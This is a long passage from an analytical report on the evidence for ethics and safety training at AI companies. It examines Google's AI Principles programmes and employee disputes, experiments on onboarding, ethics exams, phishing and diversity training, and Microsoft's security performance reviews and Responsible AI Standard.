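| What Google counted | Figure | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who had engaged in AI Principles training since late 2019 | Over 32,000 by 2022 | Below the first rung, because it records participation |
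| Employees who took the Responsible Innovation Challenge, a set of puzzles testing recall of the Principles | Over 20,000 by the end of 2022 | Below the first rung; their scores could reach it |
| Completions of the self-study ethics course | Up 23% quarter over quarter in 2022 | Below the first rung |
| Average staff rating of a course on explaining AI to users | 4.5 out of 5 | None, because it measures how useful people found the content |
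| Ethics fellows, and executives in a shorter programme | 50 and 16 | Below the first rung |
| Principles Pioneers | 423, up from 75 a year earlier | Possibly the fourth, if they tested products and reported problems |
| AI Principles reviews | Over 500 in 2023 | Possibly the fourth, if reviews changed or stopped projects |

The Challenge came closest to measuring what people had learned, because it tested their memory. But the 20,000 figure includes everyone who took part, regardless of how they scored.

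The reviews are more promising evidence because they concern real products. A team could request a review before launch, and reviewers rated how much harm the product might do. They could approve it, approve it with conditions, or reject it, and a council of senior leaders decided on applications that affected several product areas. Google listed these outcomes in its blog post but didn't say how often each occurred. The totals are also hard to reconcile. Google wrote in 2022 that it had conducted thousands of reviews since 2019, but a year later it said it had more than doubled the number of reviews to just over 500. It may have been counting different kinds of review.

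When Google was developing Imagen, its text-to-image model, reviewers worried about deepfakes, and Google stopped even its own employees from generating images of people. Employees who tried the model complained because competitors allowed it. Researchers then created 20,000 synthetic faces to check that a filter could detect photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule for other images of people. Google still declined to release Imagen at that point, partly because it tended to depict people with lighter skin. In this case, a review restrained a product while rivals had fewer limits, but Google chose the example, and there's no way to tell whether employees' ethics training contributed.

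Google has since moved this work closer to ordinary compliance. In 2022 it transferred the central Principles team to its Office of Compliance and Integrity, and in 2023 it began merging the reviews into its company-wide risk management system. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* summarises a more recent progress report mainly in terms of oversight and testing. A compliance office can make a review harder to avoid, but engineers may conclude that ethics is that office's job.

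### The moral imagination workshops

Google's most ambitious ethics training was for whole teams. Lange, Keeling and colleagues argue in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) that Google's teams settle many design choices before executives or reviewers see them. An engineer who takes an ethics course without her team may be unable to persuade her colleagues afterwards. People may even keep following a norm that few of them privately support because each assumes the others support it.

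Teams volunteer for the workshop, usually early in a project. Those attending include designers, product managers and researchers as well as software engineers. The facilitators, who have backgrounds in ethics, first talk to whoever proposed the session so that they can tailor it to the project. The workshop usually lasts one or two days and has four steps:

1. **Reflection.** Participants say what values motivate their work and describe a world in which their technology has succeeded and is everywhere. They agree on the most important values and check whether their current plans live up to them.
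2. **Expansion.** The facilitators present a story that takes the team's technology five or ten years into the future and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants play different roles and argue against one another. They also use the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device of judging an arrangement without knowing what place one would have in it, and list harms their product might cause.
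3. **Evaluation.** Facilitators introduce moral theories as ways of looking at a problem. The team uses them to weigh two values that conflict and tries to agree on what to do.
4. **Action.** The team turns its conclusions into "responsibility objectives" that can go into its product specifications or quarterly goals.

For example, a team building a voice assistant for children might start by valuing helpfulness, then play the part of a worried parent, and then commit to testing how often children tell the assistant private things. The last step matters because the team can check its work against a specification, but may forget even a good discussion by the following week.

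Lange and colleagues made a conceptual case for the method but did not measure whether it worked, and said they were studying its efficacy separately. Google's 2022 blog post claimed that workshops for 248 people in 23 teams had led to deeper, continuing consultations on ethics. That would be a change in behaviour, but Google gave no figures for it and no comparison with other teams.

A follow-up three years later, *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 70 workshops with about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. The workshops had reached fewer than 1% of Google's well over 100,000 employees. The researchers used facilitators' notes, interviews and observations of ten sessions to identify 24 ways a workshop can fail.

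In one ethics training session, a senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions the team had already made, while junior engineers kept quiet. The facilitators had people write down their answers before speaking, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging the manager. Other participants passed responsibility to someone else with phrases such as "legal would need to weigh in". Teams under pressure to deliver tended to postpone taking part when it mattered most.

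The facilitators also found that people who saw ethics as an obstacle had often just been through mandatory ethics training or an ethics review and found it disappointing or impossible to apply. If this is common, Google's large courses may have made its small workshops harder to run, and training 32,000 employees may not be better than training 10,000.

Teams showed signs of lasting attention to ethics after workshops that ended with objectives in their planning documents, but usually showed few after workshops that ended in general discussion. Writing down the objectives may have caused the difference, but teams that care more about ethics are also more likely to write objectives and remember them. The researchers did not systematically check whether teams carried out their objectives, and they acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. Much of the evidence came from the judgments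 of facilitators employed by Google, and all the teams took part willingly.

Google could have got much better evidence with little extra effort. If 40 teams had volunteered, it could have randomly chosen 20 to take the workshop immediately and had the rest take it six months later. Someone who didn't know which teams had attended could then have counted the risks each team identified in its design documents and the changes it made.

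### Ethics staff and the launch date

Willing teams may still lack the time or authority to act on what they learn. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom were or had been responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. One of the four researchers worked at Google, but the paper does not name the interviewees' companies, so its findings describe the industry rather than Google in particular.

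Most interviewees found product teams friendly but ran into difficulty when a recommendation threatened a launch. Sam (a pseudonym), a former employee of a large company, said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams might tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams also tended to consult ethics staff only after training the model, when changes were expensive. These product teams seem to have reached only the second rung, agreement.

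Performance targets made this worse. Companies measured teams by revenue or number of users, and ethics staff struggled to produce a comparable figure. One intern had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing users down, and never saw anyone find any. When another interviewee recommended a tool for checking fairness, engineers asked him whether the passing score was 80% or 85%. The question was reasonable for people who work to targets, but often there was no agreed passing score.

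Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. The intern, for example, had three bosses in three months. Because ethics staff had no formal authority, they had to persuade people one at a time. One staff member very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach is sensible, but it works only while the ethical choice is also good for the product.

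Ali and colleagues conclude that companies leave individuals to carry the risk of objecting. One man quit because he expected to discover a serious problem just before launch and have no protection if he reported it. The sample is small, and frustrated people may be more willing to talk. But many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may also have missed some of the worst experiences.

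### Three disputes that employees lost

Several interviewees cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as proof of this risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Gebru, a Black computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and said she would agree a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her.

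Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted without the required two weeks for internal review. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. Members of her team replied that Google had often let other researchers submit papers at shorter notice. If they were right, Google enforced the rule selectively, and employees could reasonably infer that the paper's subject influenced how Google applied it.

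The second dispute began in 2019, when some employees protested against Google's cloud business with US immigration authorities. Google dismissed several of them that November. Three software engineers, Paul Duke, Sophie Waldman and Rebecca Rivers, sued in a California state court two years later. Silicon UK's *Google Settles Lawsuit With Fired Engineers* reports that they accused Google of breaching their employment contracts by not honouring the "don't be evil" motto in its code of conduct. They argued that the code had obliged them to protest.

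Google said it had fired the engineers for accessing information outside the scope of their jobs. According to ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don't be evil' code*, they replied that the information was available to all employees. In a separate case, the US labour board alleged that Google had interrogated and dismissed workers to discourage legally protected activity, which the company denied. The workers settled in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, and Dave and Love reported for Reuters that the state lawsuit was also dismissed. No court ordered Google to rehire the engineers or decided whether "don't be evil" was a promise an employee could enforce.

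The third dispute concerned Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google first dismissed 28 people, and the total later reached about 50 by the organisers' count. The company said those dismissed had physically impeded others' work and blocked colleagues from entering company facilities. The organisers said some were only bystanders.

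In all three disputes, Google cited employees' conduct rather than their beliefs. Such reasons can be sincere. A company can hardly let staff occupy an executive's office whenever they think they are right, and security rules have to apply to people with good motives too. But the employees were citing broad values against the specific rules Google enforced. Specific rules will usually override broad values because breaches are easier to prove, unless the company also gives staff a specific, protected way to object.

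### Google DeepMind in 2026

In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models in classified work for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report that the government may not use the technology for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but that Google cannot veto the government's decisions. Employees would therefore have to trust the government to observe these limits.

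The 2018 letter had at least six times as many signatures, and Google gave up the contract. The smaller number in 2026 does not prove that staff care less. Some opponents of military work may have left since 2018, as Schneider's theory predicts, and others may have decided not to sign after seeing the dismissals. Google's competitors, apart from Anthropic, had accepted similar terms, so a threat to leave for a rival was probably less persuasive.

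In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who fought the deal internally, describes taking his case to Jeff Dean and writing to the chief executive. Google signed anyway. According to Turner, Hassabis then insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". The published text had changed, though Hassabis may have meant that Google's underlying values had not. Employees cannot look up those values when they want to challenge a project. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, also resigned in October, over current military contracts rather than fears of a future catastrophe.

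Other staff have tried to gain a formal say through union recognition. In April, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition. Only union members could vote, so the result does not measure opinion among the roughly 1,000 staff the unions want to represent. Their demands include restoring the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

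That right would let an engineer act on her values without first persuading her manager, which no Google course has done. But a team might lose a vital specialist halfway through a project, and the company would have to decide which objections counted as moral. If every objector moved to other work, the project would continue with only the people who had no objection to it.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, quotes a union official complaining that management had treated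 the request as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. Even a successful ballot might not settle the argument over weapons, since the recognition Google refused in May was for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday.

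## Experiments on onboarding and ethics training

The figures Google has published on its ethics courses are mostly participant counts, with no comparison to similar employees who took no course. Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries, for onboarding, licensing exams, security training and diversity courses. Most of these researchers recorded what people did afterwards, such as whether they resigned, committed misconduct or clicked on a fake email.

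### The first day at a call centre

The Indian company Wipro runs call centres that answer questions from other companies' customers. The work is stressful, agents often have to adopt a Western accent and manner, and call centres in India were losing 50% to 70% of their staff each year. *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) tested whether one extra hour of onboarding on the first day would lead more agents to stay.

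They followed 605 agents who joined between November 2010 and January 2011. Everyone received Wipro's usual onboarding, which consisted mainly of skills training. Two groups also received an extra hour, two fleece sweatshirts and a badge:

- **Personal onboarding.** A senior leader talked about how the job would let newcomers express themselves. The newcomers ranked 15 items by their usefulness on a life raft, then wrote about what was unique about them, a time when they had been at their best, and how they could repeat it in this job. They introduced themselves to their future colleagues on this basis, and their sweatshirts carried their own names.
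- **Onboarding about the company.** A senior leader and a star employee described Wipro's values and why it was an outstanding organisation. The newcomers wrote about what made them proud to join, then discussed their answers. Their sweatshirts carried the company's name.

The researchers counted departures until 30 May 2011, about seven months after the experiment began. They reported the differences between the groups as ratios, which imply these numbers:

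| Onboarding | Agents | Left by 30 May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 408 | 244 (60%) |
| Usual, plus an hour about the company | 101 | 52 (51%) |
| Usual, plus a personal hour | 96 | 39 (41%) |

If the personal hour caused the whole difference from the usual onboarding, it kept 19 of every 100 newcomers from leaving, a large effect for an intervention that took an hour and two sweatshirts.

The advantage over the hour about the company is less certain. In the raw numbers, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 41% against 51% about one time in eight. The gap became statistically significant after Cable and colleagues adjusted for agents' age, experience, sex and location, and for the customers they served. The odds of leaving (the number who left divided by the number who stayed) were about 55% higher in the company group before the adjustment and 250% higher after it.

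Such a large change suggests that the groups were not very similar to begin with. Wipro trains new agents in batches of 15 to 25, and the researchers assigned whole batches to each kind of onboarding. Each version of the extra hour therefore probably went to only about five batches, and one unusually good trainer could have affected the results. The published correlations also imply that agents in the personal group arrived with roughly 11 months more work experience than the others, and experienced agents were more likely to stay. Adjusting for experience helps, but starting with similar groups would have been better.

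Customer ratings were available for only 97 agents, all serving the same client. The average satisfaction score was 61%. After adjustment, agents with the usual onboarding scored about 10 percentage points lower than those with the personal version. Agents who had heard about the company scored about six points lower than the personal group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Cable and colleagues think the personal version did best because it let people be themselves. In their view, employees who suppress their own values and manner become exhausted, then serve customers worse and resign more often. The first day matters because newcomers are still establishing how their colleagues see them. This explanation seems plausible for people who spend all day speaking in an accent that isn't their own. But agents who told their teammates about themselves may simply have made friends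 sooner.

The researchers tested their explanation in a laboratory experiment with 175 students who joined a research team for a day. In the personal group, 43 of 58 students came back the next day for more paid work, compared with 32 of 58 in the control group and 32 of 59 in the group that heard about the team's merits. Students in the personal group also felt more able to be themselves, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in return rates.

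This laboratory experiment should carry little weight for now. Francesca Gino, one of the five researchers behind the retracted study of signatures, led its data collection. In 2023 her co-author Daniel Cable wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about who holds the data behind Gino's papers, that he and Bradley Staats did not have the laboratory data. He wrote that they had the Wipro data, which Staats had collected, and had replicated the results from it. The website does not vet these answers, and a confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from publishing the Wipro data. None of this proves the laboratory results wrong, but the finding that fewer agents left is better supported than the explanation for it.

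Cable and colleagues measured retention and customer satisfaction, but not ethical conduct or whether the hour about Wipro's values made anyone adopt them. A careless employee may do more harm by staying longer. The researchers expected onboarding centred on the organisation to change newcomers' values more than the personal version, which they thought was better for the working relationship. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explaining a safety mission to new staff is a waste of an AI company's time.

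The personal version of onboarding might still be useful to a company that hires people for their shared outlook. Cable and colleagues suggest that it could reduce the sameness that Schneider's theory predicts, because it would encourage newcomers to use their own perspectives. Anthropic, for example, might gain more from asking recruits what they think the company is getting wrong than from repeating a mission they already accept. It is unclear whether this would make them speak up more, or whether the approach suits work such as surgery, where everyone has to follow the same reliable procedure.

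### Ethics questions in a licensing exam

Research on ethics training rarely covers conduct because it is difficult to observe "both training and subsequent behavior", as Zachary Kowaleski told Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019). Investment advisers in the United States are an exception because they take a standard exam to qualify, and researchers can compare the exam they passed with records of their later misconduct.

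State securities regulators changed the Series 66 exam in January 2010, giving more space to technical material and less to rules and ethics. A candidate on a WealthManagement.com forum put the legal and ethical share at 80% before the change and 50% afterwards. The technical topics in NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) include financial ratios and types of risk. The ethics material covered matters such as an adviser's duty to put investors' interests before her own.

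The change created a natural experiment, in which an outside event rather than a researcher exposes similar people to different conditions. Advisers who qualified in 2009 had to study more ethics than those who qualified in 2011, regardless of their interest in the subject. If a bank had instead offered an optional ethics course, the most conscientious advisers might have chosen to take it, and they would probably have behaved better even without it.

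Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. If 20 of every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer version committed misconduct, we would expect about 15 of every 1,000 who passed the older one to do so. That reduction is small, but it would be well worth achieving in an occupation that handles so many households' savings.

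Comparing advisers in the same office and year removes the effects of a corrupt employer or a bad year on the stock market, but those who passed the older exam entered the profession earlier, so they may still differ in age, experience or the kind of job they expected when they joined. Some candidates may also have hurried to take the exam before it changed. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that selection into the qualification did not appear to explain the result, but a natural experiment cannot rule out such differences as convincingly as random assignment.

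The researchers also concluded that the exam affected what advisers considered acceptable, not only which rules they knew. Andrew Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder for them. That is socialisation, whereas the Dutch banker's oath may have worked mainly by making advisers fear a complaint. But the exam covered rules and ethics together, so the result does not establish how well a course on ethical principles alone would work.

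Advisers who had passed the ethics-focused exam were also more likely to leave employers that were experiencing scandals, and such departures predicted future scandals. This is some reason to treat resignations such as Jan Leike's and Jacob Coxon's as information about an AI company, although two well-publicised departures are much weaker evidence than a pattern among advisers. It also means that ethics training, like a strong mission statement, can lead the people a troubled company most needs to leave.

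### Security training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing is the use of messages to trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. Many organisations try to prevent it with a yearly course and with fake phishing emails that lead anyone who clicks to a training page. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied both methods at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre where 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023.

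The yearly course made no detectable difference. Employees who had completed it within the past month were about as likely to click as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. Because the course was compulsory, the researchers could not compare these employees with people who had never taken it, so they would have missed a benefit that lasted for years. Such a benefit seems unlikely, though, because in earlier studies scores on security quizzes fell back to their original level within about five months.

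For the training pages, the medical centre randomly divided employees into five groups of roughly 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. The other four groups saw different training pages, which were either static or interactive and either generic or adapted to the email that had fooled them. Employees in these four groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The effect is very unlikely to be chance, but the content of the email mattered far more:

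| Simulated email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Because of these differences, a study without a control group can be misleading. If a company sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June, its click rate would fall from about 31% to 3% even if nobody had learned anything. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

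The gain was small partly because only people who clicked saw any training, and about 10% of employees clicked in a typical exercise. The 1.7 points are therefore an average over everyone in the training groups, including many who had not yet seen a training page. If a third of them had seen one by a typical month, and all the benefit went to that third, those people would have clicked about five points less often (1.7 ÷ ⅓ ≈ 5). Even then, they would be vulnerable to a convincing email, such as one about vacations.

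Most employees also paid little attention. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and only 24% were completed. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one but didn't finish it. Employees who finished a static session did no better than those who didn't, and each additional static session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failure.

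Employees chose whether to finish their training, so it would be premature to conclude that interactive training works and static training does harm. Conscientious people may be more likely to answer every question, and only people who keep clicking on phishing emails can complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues reply that if conscientiousness were the whole explanation, people who completed static training should have done better too. This is reasonable, but answering a series of questions takes more persistence than scrolling to the end of a page, so different kinds of people may have finished each type of training.

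Phishing training has usually done much better in laboratory studies than in workplace trials, probably because laboratory volunteers actually read it. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, which found that people given training pages did worse than those given none. In a smaller follow-up, Lain's team found that training worked no better than an email warning employees about the consequences of failing again. A reminder may have provided most of the benefit, as it apparently did for Dutch bank advisers asked about their oath.

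Ho and colleagues recommend spending more on technical protection, such as password managers that enter a password only on the correct website. An AI company could similarly use software that blocks a launch until the required test results are on file. This would protect against an engineer forgetting her training, but a manager with permission could still override the block.

### Diversity training and the gap between attitudes and behaviour

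In *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2019), Chang and colleagues tested an online course designed to improve how employees treated women. They randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a large global organisation to either diversity training or an unrelated course, then measured attitudes and real workplace decisions for up to 20 weeks.

The training improved attitudes among groups that were initially less supportive of women, but did not detectably change their behaviour. It did change some behaviour among groups that were already strongly supportive. Chang and colleagues concluded that a single course was unlikely to solve the problem, particularly because it had the least effect on the behaviour of the people employers most wanted to influence.

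This resembles Ladd's complaint that the people who most need a code of ethics ignore it, except that the training did persuade some of these people to agree with its message. The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety course after which impatient engineers said that testing mattered more than they had thought, but kept asking for the same launch dates. An attitude survey would show an improvement, and the company might reasonably but wrongly think it had solved the problem.

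People who were already supportive may have needed only a prompt, because they agreed with the aim but had not thought about how to act on it. Similarly, a course might tell a cautious engineer whom to call about a suspicious test result. It would then increase reporting without making anyone care more about safety.

Diversity training in general has a better record than this one experiment suggests. Bezrukova and colleagues (2016) pooled 260 samples in a meta-analysis and found larger effects on how people rated the training and what they knew than on their attitudes and behaviour. Gains in knowledge tended to last, but improvements in attitudes faded. A company that surveys its staff on the last day of a course will therefore tend to measure attitudes when they are most improved.

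### Which ethics courses work better?

Meta-analyses of ethics courses have found modest benefits on average. Waples and colleagues (2009) pooled evaluations of 25 business ethics programmes and found an improvement of about 0.29 standard deviations. Watts and colleagues (2017) found a larger gain, about 0.48, across 66 studies of courses for scientists. A gain of 0.29 standard deviations would move an average person from the middle of an untrained group to the 61st percentile, and a gain of 0.48 to the 68th.

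These averages combine different outcomes, including knowledge of the rules, moral reasoning and responses to written dilemmas. Most of these outcomes are on the lower rungs of the ladder of evidence, and a gain of 0.48 standard deviations does not mean a 48% fall in misconduct. Researchers often test participants soon after a course, on material similar to what was taught. Many courses are also for students, who are not under pressure from a manager to finish a product.

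Course design matters a good deal. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985) examined 55 studies that used the same test of moral reasoning. Programmes in which people discussed moral dilemmas raised scores by about 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for conventional academic courses. Programmes shorter than about three weeks had very little effect. These results favour case discussions and repeated practice over a single lecture.

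Katsarov and colleagues (2022) analysed 30 studies of research integrity training, which covers matters such as honest reporting of data, and examined each type of outcome separately. Participants gained more knowledge when the training was tailored to them and had them discuss ethical standards and apply those standards in practice. For the other outcomes, the most effective courses involved participants emotionally in deciding how to deal with a problem. Courses based mainly on intellectual debate did significantly worse.

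On this evidence, the role play in Google's moral imagination workshops is more promising than the workshops' discussion of moral theories, and both are more promising than a quiz about Google's AI Principles. A course for AI developers might give a team the test results from a past release that went wrong, have them decide under time pressure whether to launch, and then reveal what happened. The team could repeat the exercise every few months with a different case, to learn to recognise a kind of mistake and not just one famous disaster, like the Volkswagen scandal in the ACM code experiment.

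### Applying the results to AI developers

None of these experiments was designed to study AI developers. The phishing study probably applies to them most directly, because employees of an AI company receive deceptive emails just as hospital staff do. Its results are a reason to give little credit to a promise of regular security training, such as Anthropic's, unless the company also measures the training's effect.

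The adviser study suggests that requiring engineers at an AI company to pass a demanding exam before they can approve a release would be more useful than another compulsory course. Advisers had to learn the material to qualify for their profession, whereas the hospital's employees could close the training page immediately. An exam would work best for clear duties, such as reporting a failed test or not changing an evaluation after seeing its results. It would help less with deciding whether an ambiguous result justifies a month's delay, because even experienced safety researchers may disagree.

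The Wipro result is harder to apply to AI developers. An AI researcher with valuable shares and several job offers has very different reasons to stay than a call-centre agent does, and a company worried about safety should care about which people stay, not only how many. The basic method is still easy to copy if the company includes enough batches of recruits to even out differences between trainers.

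It is harder to choose an outcome that occurs often enough to measure. If training reduced serious misconduct by a quarter, from 20 to 15 cases per 1,000 employees, a company would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold. The two groups together would be roughly four times the size of Anthropic's workforce. Kowaleski and colleagues could study rare misconduct because their data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives.

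AI companies could instead adapt simulated phishing by occasionally planting an error in a set of test results, such as a safety score copied from an older model, and recording whether the reviewing engineer reports it. If half of untrained engineers reported the error and training raised this to 65%, about 170 engineers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The company would have to remove the error before anyone used the results for a real decision. It should also promise, as UC San Diego Health did, that nobody's performance in the exercise would affect their employment, since engineers who feared for their jobs might focus more on spotting the drills than on checking the model.

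## Microsoft: safety and security in training and performance reviews

Since August 2024, Microsoft has asked every employee to account for their security work in performance reviews, which influence pay and promotion. UC San Diego Health, by contrast, promised its staff that clicking on a simulated phishing email would not affect their employment. Microsoft's policy is the best documented case of an AI developer making a value part of every employee's review, although that value is protection against attackers, not the safety of AI models. Microsoft covers model safety in a separate responsible AI programme, which relies on internal rules and compulsory training.

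### The instruction to "do security"

In May and June 2023 a Chinese hacking group known as Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's email service. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the group appears to have reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major incidents, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*, a Vietnamese profile of Microsoft's chief executive published by VietnamPlus, recounts that the board also found the intrusion preventable and said Microsoft had given too little priority to investing in security. By the time the board reported, Microsoft had disclosed a second break-in, in which Russian state hackers read executives' email.

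Chief executive Nadella (2024) told staff in *Prioritizing security above all else* that when security conflicts with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of releasing new features or supporting old systems. Security would also count in hiring and rewards, and part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security milestones.

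The memo's instruction is more useful to an engineer than OpenAI's mission statement because it ranks two aims that often conflict. An engineer can quote it to a manager who wants to ship a product with a known security flaw. It is less helpful when nobody knows whether the product has a flaw. Another week of checking nearly always improves security a little, so anyone who took the memo literally would never release anything. Someone still has to decide when to stop checking.

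### What employees write and managers judge

Microsoft calls its performance review "Connect", and most employees have two or three a year. Kathleen Hogan, then the head of human resources, announced on 5 August 2024 that everyone would have a "Security Core Priority" in it, alongside existing priorities on diversity and on the duties of managers. Her memo, which GeekWire published, describes a process with these steps:

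1. At the first Connect of the fiscal year, the employee adopts a security priority. Part of the text is the same for everyone. In an optional section, she can write what she will do in her own role.
2. At later Connects, she and her manager discuss her progress and impact. TechRadar's *Microsoft makes security a ‘core priority’ for all employees* adds that staff have to show which security changes they have made.
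3. The manager takes this into account when recommending rewards. An internal FAQ, quoted in heise's *Microsoft*, describes impact on security as an important factor in that recommendation.

For example, an engineer who maintains a login service might commit to removing old passwords from its code, then report in January that she has removed 80% of them. An employee with nothing to report could miss a promotion or pay rise, according to HR Grapevine's *Microsoft CPO tells staff* (2024).

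Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how much pay depended on security work, so an engineer deciding whether to spend a month on old passwords could not calculate what that month would earn her. The company did give a figure for a one-time award it had announced the week before, worth 10% to 25% of each employee's annual bonus, but it did not say the award was connected with security.

Hogan insisted that the priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". The optional section lets people write something specific, but they can also leave it blank. As Zohar and Luria would predict, how seriously a team takes the exercise will depend largely on its manager, because the manager decides how long the conversation lasts.

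Microsoft's wider performance review partly favours security. Until 2013 the company used forced ranking, which required managers to give low grades to some members of each team, so an engineer who helped a colleague might lower her own standing. According to VietnamPlus, the replacement covers an employee's own impact, her contribution to colleagues' success, and her use of others' work. An engineer who spends a week fixing another team's flaw can now claim credit for it.

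"Impact" is an awkward measure of security work, however, because the best outcome is that nothing happens. A manager can see a new scanning tool but not an intrusion that careful design prevented two years later, so an engineer may reasonably choose to build the tool even if the design matters more.

### Security in executives' pay

Microsoft uses a more explicit formula to tie its top executives' pay to security. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a yearly document for shareholders, reports that the board added security to the assessment of executives' "operational" performance for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Security is one of three categories in that assessment, which determines 30% of the chief executive's cash bonus and 50% of the other top executives'. Financial targets determine the rest.

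Nadella's cash bonus made up about an eighth of his target pay for the year, and shares made up 83%. The operational assessment determined 30% of the bonus, or about 4% of his total target pay, and security was only part of that assessment. The rest of his pay depended mostly on how the business performed.

He did well under the formula. GeekWire reports a score of 117% of target for financial results and 151.67% for operational performance, which together produced a bonus of $9.56 million. By Microsoft's weights, the operational score accounts for about $3.4 million of that, in a year when Nadella earned roughly $97 million. The following year his pay fell to $90.6 million, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes to weaker revenue from Xbox, the games business. His cash bonus rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's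 *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*

The largest visible penalty came before the formula existed. After the breaches, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for fiscal 2024 and received $5.2 million, though his total pay was $79.1 million. Staff can understand the signal when a chief executive gives up money, but Nadella did so voluntarily. A formula that took away a similar sum after a bad year would also bind his successors.

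Nadella's memo did sensibly tie leaders' pay to progress on security plans and milestones rather than to the number of breaches. Executives whose bonuses depended on having few breaches would have a reason to conceal them.

### The Responsible AI Standard and the 99% course

Microsoft's rules for AI are in the Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy that the company first wrote in 2019, updated in 2022 and has now rebuilt. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a team first establishes whether it is building a model, a platform for developers, or an application. Each type has core requirements for finding, measuring and reducing risks. Further requirements apply in particular cases, such as highly capable models, AI agents that act on their own, and chatbots that users may come to depend on emotionally.

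An employee preparing a release answers a few factual questions, and software then directs her to the requirements that apply. Specialists must review some uses more closely, including systems that could affect a person's legal status or access to services such as healthcare, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft conducted more than 450 of these reviews, along with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

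This process has an advantage over a yearly course because employees get the questions when they have a release to decide on, much as the Dutch bank customers asked about the oath just before seeking advice. Its weakness is that the team answering the questions also wants to launch, so Microsoft has added quality checks. As at Google, the number of reviews doesn't show how many products the reviews changed or stopped.

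Microsoft also requires all its staff to take "Trust Code", a course on its standards of business conduct that includes responsible AI. Its completion rate hardly changes:

| Where the figure appears | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| First transparency report, 2024, according to AI Business' *Microsoft Highlights Responsible AI Efforts in New Report* | 99% |
| Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) | 99%, as of 22 January 2025 |
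| 2026 transparency report | 99%, for the latest edition |

These figures measure only course completion, and because everyone has to take the course, there is no untrained group for comparison.

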